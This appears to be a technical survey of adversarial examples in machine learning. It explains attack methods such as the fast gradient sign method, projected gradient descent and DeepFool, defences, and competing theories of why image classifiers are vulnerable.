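# Adversarial examples in machine learning: scientific insight and security risk

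## What adversarial examples are and why two fields study them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known one, an attacker adds a faint, calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labels the original correctly but labels the altered version "gibbon" with high confidence, though a person sees no difference between the two. A junk email with a paragraph of innocent words pasted at the end to get it past a spam filter is also an adversarial example. Computer-security researchers have studied such altered spam since 2004. Researchers in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks, began studying altered photographs about ten years later. Both groups now use the term "adversarial example" and most of the same mathematics, but they do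 not always mean the same thing by the term.

### Two definitions

The original definition of an adversarial example is narrow. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for an image that a network misclassifies after an imperceptibly small change (the perturbation) to an image it had classified correctly. Many researchers still use this definition, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with it.

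The broad definition comes from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which covers any inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". It sets no limit on the size of a change and doesn't require an original input. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote that post and says he coined the term while helping with the 2013 paper, defends this wider usage, though he concedes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the field has no agreed definition. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He looked for a setting odd enough to fool the model and didn't alter any pixels. He also argues that the model should be judged against the correct answer rather than human opinion, because people fall for illusions too. He counts failed attempts as adversarial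 examples, since otherwise every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

David Evans, a security researcher at the University of Virginia, offered an intermediate definition in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018). It still starts from an original input, but it allows changes of any size as long as the altered version preserves the behaviour that matters. A malicious PDF qualifies if it still attacks the victim's computer and the detector labels it benign, however much of the file the attacker has changed. Among the papers at the workshop where he was speaking, Evans counted six that limited the distance from the original and three that preserved behaviour.

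The choice of definition matters because it determines what counts as evidence. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches commonly crop the picture to evade copyright filters, according to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The cropped video is a real-world adversarial example under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, because any viewer can see the crop. The narrow definition therefore covers a great deal of laboratory evidence and very few real crimes. The broad definition covers more of those crimes, but researchers must then show that the laboratory work explains them. The definition also affects how defences are judged, since a model that withstands every tiny change to a photograph solves the narrow problem but may do little to solve the broad one.

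### The attacker's optimisation problem

A great advantage of the narrow definition is that it is easy to express mathematically. A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image input is a long list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. The function also has many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. The loss, L, measures how wrong the output is for an input x whose true label is y. It is close to zero when the model assigns nearly all its confidence to y, and large when it assigns little. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number that might change, the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases.

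Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters and adjusts them to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels so that the loss goes up. Somewhere along the way the image crosses a decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible inputs where the classifier's answer changes. In symbols, the attacker wants to

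maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where δ is the perturbation and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change the rules allow. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of δ.

The two most common norms are L∞ and L2. Consider a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, represented by 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Image files usually store each number in 256 steps, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use the smallest step, 1/255, as their reference point for a change too fine to matter. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. With a limit of ε = 8/255, every number may move by up to eight steps, so a stored brightness of 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who changes every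 number by the full L∞ limit produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74. But an L2 limit of 1.74 would also allow the attacker to turn one black pixel white and leave the rest of the image unchanged, which the L∞ limit forbids.

Real attackers face no limit on how much they can alter an image, but researchers set one partly because it makes tests easier to mark. Goodfellow explains that an experimenter needs to know the right answer for each altered image without paying someone to look at it. If the limit is too small to change what the picture shows, the original label still applies. Some norms are poor at separating changes that alter the label from those that don't. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, he found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2, while a 4 with light random noise was 4.8 from its clean original. In L∞, the noisy 4 was only 0.3 from its original,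 while any two different digits were at least 0.76 apart (excluding 1s, since many of them look like 7s).

Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a network of any interest, so attackers approximate. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

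δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

For logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, this single step gives the exact answer. Neural networks curve, and there it pays to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. That is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted as their main attack. It runs as follows:

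1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Where the total change now exceeds the budget, pull it back to the edge.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

The loss has many separate peaks, and the procedure could in principle stop on a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The peaks they reached were far apart but nearly the same height. This is a good reason to trust the method but not a proof, as they admit, because there could be a much higher, isolated peak that gradient steps rarely find. A failed attack may have been too weak, so accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

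### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attack that uses full knowledge of the model is called white-box, and one without access to its internals is called black-box. Researchers use "black-box" loosely. Some black-box attackers can send the model as many queries as they like and see its confidence in every label, others see only its final answer, and others can't query it at all. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, add a grey-box category for partial knowledge. They doubt that complete ignorance ever occurs, since anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows at least that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

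Black-box attacks are practical because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting examples to the target. OpenAI notes that if the target accepts queries, the attacker can label the substitute's training data with the target's answers, which makes the substitute more like the target. Transfer is unreliable, though. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transferred examples.

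Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose. An intruder trying to get through a door controlled by face recognition, for example, needs a targeted attack, because the system has to mistake them for someone with access. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

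Two numbers then describe a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. The obvious way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two layers,

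min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it minimizes the loss after the attack. In practice, the trainer attacks the current network on a batch of images, updates the parameters on the attacked images, and repeats the process with the next batch, computing a new attack because the network has changed. An earlier version by Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step attack and weighted clean and attacked images equally. It cut a digit classifier's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this is less impressive than it seems because those images came from the same weak attack used in training. If the trainer could find the true inner maximum and make the loss there small, no perturbation within the budget would fool the network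 on the training inputs. Gradient steps only estimate that maximum, so the procedure can't guarantee this.

### Spam filters, malware and photographs

Security researchers reached their version of the problem from practice. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all data-mining methods assume the data don't change in response to the miner. But spammers and fraudsters adapt to filters, so a filter can decay quickly after release. A year later, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied a trick already popular with spammers, padding a message with words typical of legitimate mail. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), they found that random or merely common words did not get spam past a naive Bayes filter, a simple type that adds up evidence from individual words. In *Adversarial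 Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that earlier work had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier. They gave methods for working out a linear filter's rules from the outside, a form of the black-box problem, eight years before the term "adversarial examples" was in use.

Linear filters are easy to evade because each word has a fixed weight, so the spammer can change the words with the most weight first. Many people hoped that nonlinear models would hold up better. Biggio and Roli recall that as late as 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and credited the nonlinearity. But that attack worked well only against linear models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues including Šrndić and Laskov, used gradients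 to attack nonlinear classifiers directly. The attack lowered the detector's maliciousness score step by step while keeping the file within a maximum distance of the original, which is the optimisation problem above with a different score.

Their version reflects its origins in security. They looked for the most convincing fake within a set limit on changes, rather than the smallest change that would work, because a defender could catch a file that barely crosses the boundary by slightly adjusting the threshold. They let the attacker add content to a PDF but not remove any, since removal was not feasible. They also found that following the gradient alone could lead far from any real file, where the detector's score means little, so they added a term that pulls the fake towards known legitimate files. Even an attacker without access to the detector could train a surrogate on similar data.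 The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that adding fewer than ten keywords could be enough to evade the linear detector, and that the nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

Szegedy and colleagues instead wanted to understand what image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, they searched for the smallest change that would switch an image's label because they expected it to show up in the object or its background. The changes they found were invisible, and many also fooled other networks. They fixed the wrong label and minimised the L2 size of the perturbation, whereas the security formulation fixes a limit on the perturbation's size. Biggio and Roli argue that minimising the perturbation is a sensible way to measure a network's sensitivity but not its security, since an attacker has no reason to stop at the minimum. Deep-learning researchers have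 since largely moved to a fixed limit, which Evans calls the "Biggio" definition, but have kept the perturbations small.

Who discovered adversarial examples first is slightly contentious. Biggio and Roli complain that newer papers date the whole field from 2014 and rediscover old results. They have a stake in the question, but the record from 2004 onwards supports them. Goodfellow calls the two discoveries of 2013 concurrent and grants that the security paper appeared earlier that year. He also gives a plausible explanation for why deep learning researchers became interested so late. Until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that a deliberately caused mistake was unremarkable.

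The two fields have never agreed on what adversarial examples are evidence of. Szegedy and colleagues took them as a sign of blind spots in what a network learns from its data. OpenAI presented them as a danger to deployed systems, using the example of a self-driving car and a doctored stop sign. Mądry and colleagues thought they were both. Yet by 2018 Goodfellow himself was calling the standard test with a fixed perturbation budget a toy game, useful for basic research but of little practical relevance to security, and he, Gilmer and colleagues argued this at length. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the sceptics' complaint concerns security. One can accept all of it and still think that an invisible perturbation reveals something about how networks learn. The cropped boxing match could equally do real damage and teach us almost nothing about neural networks.

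## Mathematical explanations: linearity, dimension and limited data

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found a barely visible adversarial perturbation for every image they tried. Their networks included small digit classifiers, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a network trained on about ten million images from YouTube. On MNIST, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), reduced accuracy to zero. Random changes did far less harm. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

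This seemed paradoxical because the digit networks misclassified only about 2% of new digits, yet every digit had an error right next to it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors sit in tiny "pockets" that ordinary test images almost never land in, but that are scattered so finely that every image has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that gets the sign of every irrational number right and the sign of every rational number wrong. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier would almost certainly pass a random test, although it errs arbitrarily close to every number it gets right. The comparison doesn't explain why training would produce such a decision boundary. Szegedy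 and colleagues suspected that a deep network's many nonlinear layers made it possible.

### Transfer between separately trained models

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples come from overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data that don't recur in new data. If they did, networks trained on different images should be vulnerable to different adversarial examples. The researchers split MNIST's 60,000 training images in half and trained networks on each half. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5% to 8% in networks trained on the other half, against 2% to 3% for random noise of the same size. This effect was weak, but when they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size still caused less than 3%. The networks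 seem to be vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions, though not at exactly the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that different models also tend to give the same wrong answer. They made adversarial digits to fool a deep network, then tested them on a classifier with no hidden layers. When both models were wrong, their answers matched 84.6% of the time. The researchers also averaged twelve networks trained from different random starting points, which should have cancelled out the quirks of any one network. Attacks on the whole group still caused a 91.1% error rate.

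So each model's own overfitting doesn't explain adversarial examples. But transfer doesn't rule out limited data as a cause, because two models that both learned from too few images could make the same mistake.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite of the pockets theory. In their view networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score w·x. A perturbation δ changes that score by w·δ. If no input may move by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

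δ = ε · sign(w), which raises the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε·m·d,

where d is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows with their number.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each input by a single brightness step of 1/255. The score can then move by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. In logistic regression, that is enough to turn 95% confidence in one class into 95% confidence in the other. If a coin flip instead decides whether each input goes up or down by 1/255, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only √150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 0.015. Both perturbations change every input by the same amount, but the attacker's shifts the score about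 388 times as far as a typical random one.

This also explains why training on noisy images is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise as large as the attack, but the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits.

Deep networks aren't linear, of course, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Engineers favour components that behave linearly over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train. For a small δ, the loss is then roughly

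L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(x, y).

Replacing the weights with the gradient turns the rule for a linear classifier into the fast gradient sign method. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses the method's success as its main evidence for linearity, since a one-step attack designed for a linear function shouldn't work well on a function with errors scattered in tiny pockets. The attack produced an 87% error rate on a version of CIFAR-10. As an image moved steadily along the attack direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, so the errors fill broad regions. This also makes transfer easier to understand, because an attacker needs only roughly the right direction and models trained on the same task learn similar weights.

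The assumption of local linearity is not literally true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks whose output is made up of many linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. The paper treats this as a refutation, which seems too strong, because the slope can change many times and still point uphill, and a one-step attack needs nothing more. But the finding does show that the linear account is an approximation, as does the fact that attackers do better when they recompute the gradient as they go.

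### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin raised a more basic objection that applies even to exactly linear classifiers. An attack's effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, but so can the score. In the example above, suppose half the weights are positive. An image that is white wherever the weight is positive and black everywhere else would score about 750, and a shift of 5.9 would hardly matter. To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. The larger images had over fifty times as many inputs, but the change per pixel needed to fool the classifier stayed about the same.

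They also built a case where a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier gives the left half almost no weight and the right half equal weight throughout. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and by then a person couldn't name the class either.

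Linearity is therefore not sufficient, and neither is a large number of inputs. The enlarged digits are weaker evidence than the black and white images, since stretching a picture adds pixels without adding much independent information. The linear explanation also requires that the scores of real images be small compared with what an attacker can add by changing every input in the right direction.

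Tanay and Griffin's own theory describes how that condition can arise. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose a boundary separates two classes well and is then tilted along a direction in which the images barely vary. Nearly every image stays on the correct side, so test accuracy hardly changes, but the boundary now runs much closer to the images. In one of their calculations, the data vary a thousand times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees along the direction with less variation changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it reduces the distance from a typical image to the boundary to about a sixth of its earlier value.

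Tanay and Griffin found that overfitting can cause this tilt. They replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, which no classifier could learn to label correctly. A classifier trained with regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting every example, ignored most of the noise and stayed robust. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every training image by tilting almost 90 degrees from the sensible boundary. Its adversarial perturbations were faint and speckled, like those that fool deep networks. They conjectured that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same problem, but admitted they didn't know how to regularise a deep network well enough to prevent it. Even for linear models, the penalty worked only when they applied it to raw pixels. After a standard preprocessing step that magnifies the low-variance directions, a regularised classifier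 had just 1.5% test error but could be fooled by a change of about 10⁻¹⁸.

The geometry of tilting is sound, but if overfitting causes the tilt, it is hard to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If noise in one training set caused the tilt, a network trained on other images should tilt differently. The tilts would agree if the low-variance directions carried real information about the label. This is the idea behind non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

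### Test error in high dimensions

Errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to everything, without filling the space with pockets. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They generated points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier had to identify which sphere a point came from.

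They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more. It made no mistakes, which suggests an error rate below about one in ten million. An attack still found errors reliably, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The attack never left the sphere, so the network was misclassifying legitimate inputs. This is a problem for any theory in which adversarial examples must lie outside the range of real data, such as Tanay and Griffin's.

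The theorem behind this concerns any model at all. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. To keep errors as far away as possible, a model would have to gather them all in one round cap at a pole. But in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so even a cap covering 1% of it reaches almost to the equator and is close to nearly every point.

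With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10. At an error rate of one in ten million, the distance is 0.23, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles it. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three different designs, and the distances were close to the theoretical limit whenever errors were frequent enough to measure.

Robustness is still possible despite this limit, and the training procedure is part of the problem. A simpler network, trained on the same 50 million points, learned a perfect boundary with no adversarial examples. When the researchers trained it on only a million points, 325 of its 500 coefficients ended up outside the correct range, but the mistakes cancelled so well on typical inputs that the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. They also started one network at a perfect solution and kept training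 it. Adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps, even though the average loss fell. Standard training minimises average loss, and here that reduced worst-case accuracy. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres, which counts how many training points lie within a set distance of a new input.

The theorem assumes that data are spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are not. Gilmer and colleagues checked how much this matters on MNIST. They constructed a region that contained 1% of the images and lay an average distance of 6.59 from the rest, by placing it far out along the direction in which digits vary most. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away on average, so its errors could have been about five times as far away. They also constructed a region that contained 0.01% of the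 images and lay an average distance of only 0.084 from the rest, by placing it along a direction of low variance. For real images, the location of the errors therefore matters as much as their number, and the worst locations are along low-variance directions, as we would expect from boundary tilting. Adversarial training also makes image classifiers more robust without lowering their test error, which the sphere theorem would rule out for a model already at the limit.

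### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many training examples a robust classifier needs. Their main model has two classes, each a round cloud of normally distributed points, centred at θ and −θ. A typical coordinate of θ has size about 1. The noise on each coordinate is much larger, on the order of d^(1/4), where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, this is about 7.

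A learner in this setting can reach 99% clean accuracy from a single example, simply by using that example as its weights. Most of each weight is noise, but the small signal adds up over thousands of coordinates. Unfortunately, an attacker can exploit the noise in the weights as well. Leaving constants aside, the argument runs as follows:

1. The score of a typical input is about d.
2. After averaging n examples, the noise left in each weight is about d^(1/4)/√n.
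3. While that noise is larger than the signal, an attacker with budget ε can shift the score by about ε · d · d^(1/4)/√n.
4. For the shift to be smaller than the score, n must exceed about ε²√d.

For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for the larger images above. This extends the linear explanation by attributing the bad weights to a lack of data.

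The steps above cover one simple linear method, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every algorithm has a robust error close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. In their proof, a single perturbation computed from the training data works against every model trained on those data. So limited data can make adversarial examples transfer between models with different designs. But the proof doesn't cover networks trained on separate halves of a dataset, so it can't fully explain the transfer Szegedy and colleagues saw.

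This result may not carry over to photographs, because the two classes in the theorem are symmetrical clouds of independent noise and photographs are not. A small change to the data can also remove the result. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs that can only be +1 or −1. A linear classifier still needs many examples to become robust on these inputs, but a classifier that first rounds each input back to +1 or −1 erases any perturbation smaller than 1 and becomes robust after a single example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a digit network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed. The same step made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, so robustness on MNIST is a poor guide to robustness on colour photographs.

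Their experiments support the general claim better than the theorem does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced a network that correctly classified nearly all its training images even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images, so its robustness did not generalize well to new images. On SVHN, a collection of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training examples than robust accuracy did. These results show that a shortage of data limits robustness, but not how much data would be enough or whether the √d rule holds for photographs.

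### Too few parameters

A robust function can't change too steeply, since a steep slope lets a small change in the input cause a large change in the output. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope a function has anywhere. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on it for each of AlexNet's eight main layers, and the limits multiply to nearly 800,000. They noted that a large limit doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out.

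Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit from the other side. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d inputs, more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its steepest slope must then be at least

√(nd / p).

About n parameters are normally enough to fit n examples, but a model of that size has a slope of at least √d somewhere, where d is the input dimension. To keep the slope below a fixed bound as d grows, a model needs about nd parameters, d times as many.

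The proof uses isoperimetry, the same kind of high-dimensional geometry as the sphere theorem. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function has almost the same value on nearly all inputs. A fixed function with slope at most S therefore matches n noisy labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/S²). A family of models with p parameters effectively contains about exp(p) different functions, so it probably doesn't contain one that fits the labels unless p is at least about nd/S².

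The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The data satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This holds for normal distributions, spheres and some curved surfaces of lower dimension. No one has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so one can only hope that it holds there too.
- The labels contain some noise. This is plausible for photographs, but the amount is hard to measure. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively equate it with the error rate of good ordinary models. A trainer who stops before the model fits the noise avoids the theorem's conclusion.
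- The model depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large. Ordinary networks meet this condition.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the result to real datasets, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They replaced the pixel count with a guess at the number of directions in which images really vary. For MNIST, the estimate was 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the estimate was 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The MNIST agreement is encouraging but loose. The theorem concerns training error and L2 slopes, while the experiments measured test accuracy under L∞ attacks, and the guess at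 the number of directions leaves a lot of room to adjust the estimate.

Later theory has mostly relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes two of the three, including isoperimetry itself. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to a wider class of data distributions, to uneven mixtures, to models with several outputs and to data points that depend on one another. The extension to several outputs is useful because image classifiers give a score for every label. The 2026 paper also states its constants, which show how far the guarantee is from practice. For the basic version of the law to hold with 99% probability for a model that beats the noise level by 0.1, the theorem requires about three million training examples, fifty times as many as MNIST has, and the slope it guarantees includes a factor of 1/512. The paper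 strengthens the case that the scaling is general, without adding evidence that it explains any particular network's errors.

### Where the explanations conflict

The pockets theory and the linear explanation compete, and the evidence favours the linear one. Errors fill broad regions, one gradient step usually finds them, and separately trained models share them. Szegedy and colleagues were right that errors can be rare yet close to every input, but the spheres example shows that this doesn't require finely scattered pockets.

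Most of the other explanations can be true together. Many weak inputs can add up to a large effect because the boundary is tilted, and the boundary can be tilted because there is too little data. Schmidt and colleagues' example of two clouds shows all of this. The requirements for data and model size are also compatible, but in practice collecting more images to meet the data requirement increases the model size needed, because the required number of parameters is about nd.

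The main disagreement is over what would fix the problem. On the spheres, a model already at the theoretical limit can become more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. In the two-cloud model, clean accuracy can be nearly perfect while robust accuracy is very poor, and the solution is more data. Tanay and Griffin propose better regularisation. The MNIST calculation is evidence against lower test error being the only way to improve robustness on images, and the gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 supports the view that the amount of data matters. Measurements of how close decision boundaries are to real images are relevant to Tanay and Griffin's proposal.

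Schmidt and colleagues also object to a separate theorem, by Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi, that limits the robustness of every possible classifier. Such a limit applies to human vision too, so it can't explain why people easily recognise images that fool a network. Much the same objection applies to the sphere theorem, since people also make ordinary errors. A full explanation has to involve a difference between networks and people. One candidate is the non-robust features that networks learn from their data. Another is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap and interfere. Neither follows from the number of pixels or parameters alone, and testing them requires experiments on trained networks.

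## Measuring decision boundaries and overfitting

The distance from an image to the decision boundary is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the image's label. An attack that searches for this smallest perturbation, rather than any perturbation within a fixed size limit, can therefore be used to measure that distance. Researchers have used such attacks to measure how close decision boundaries are to real images, and in which directions, which helps to choose between the mathematical explanations. They have also used adversarial examples to study overfitting.

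### DeepFool

Much of this work relies on an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed to find very small perturbations quickly. For a linear classifier with two classes, the method is exact. The sign of the score f(x) = w·x + b decides the class, and the shortest route to the boundary, where the score is zero, runs along w:

distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖,  step = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²,

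with lengths measured in L2. Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1). The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 and the length of w is 5, so the boundary is 8/5 = 1.6 away. The step is −8/25 times (3, 4), or (−0.96, −1.28). It leads to the point (2.04, −0.28), where the score is exactly zero. To get across the boundary, DeepFool makes the step 2% longer, which brings the score to −0.16.

Neural networks aren't linear, so one such step usually misses. DeepFool therefore treats the network as linear at the current point, takes the step, and repeats the calculation from the new point. With several classes, it works as follows:

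1. Compute every class's score, and the gradient of each score, at the current point.
2. For each wrong class, estimate the distance to its boundary with the original class, by dividing the gap between the two scores by the length of the difference between their gradients.
3. Step to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. If the label hasn't changed, return to step 1.
5. Add up all the steps and lengthen the total by 2%.

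Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the score is x₁² + x₂² − 1, and the input is (2, 0). The true distance to the boundary is 1. At the input, the score is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0), so the first step has length 0.75. The next two steps have lengths of about 0.225 and 0.025, for a total of just under 1, and the extra 2% moves the point across the boundary. This is a version of Newton's method for solving equations. On real networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough.

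"DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" summarised a network's robustness by dividing the L2 length of each perturbation by that of the image and averaging over the test images. For GoogLeNet, the average was 0.19% with DeepFool and 4.7% with the fast gradient sign method, about 25 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because the paper used a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than necessary. The older method also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits L∞ better than L2. Measured in L∞ on smaller networks, the gap was only two- to threefold.

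### Why a weak attack overstates the distance

At each step, DeepFool moves toward the boundary that appears nearest from the current point, so it can miss a nearer one elsewhere. The size of a successful perturbation is therefore only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary. Measured robust accuracy is also an upper bound, and in both cases a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

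The choice of attack used to measure robustness can reverse the conclusion of an experiment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network on images generated with the fast gradient sign method and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. Measurements with DeepFool showed that the first pass made the network less robust. Measurements with the fast gradient sign method did not show this decline and exaggerated the later improvement.

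Gradients can also vanish. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) found that when they trained networks well past their best test performance, the gradient far from the boundary was often so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The fast gradient sign method then has no direction to follow, although the boundary is still there. Some defences also obstruct the attack this way, without moving the boundary.

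### One perturbation for most images

DeepFool computes a separate perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether one perturbation could fool a network on most images. They made several passes through 10,000 training photographs from ImageNet, taking them one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change a photograph's label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, added it to the perturbation, and shrank the total to fit the size limit.

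The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 10 brightness steps out of 255 (an L∞ limit), which is hard to see. They changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on which of six networks they targeted. A perturbation built from only 500 photographs, which left out at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

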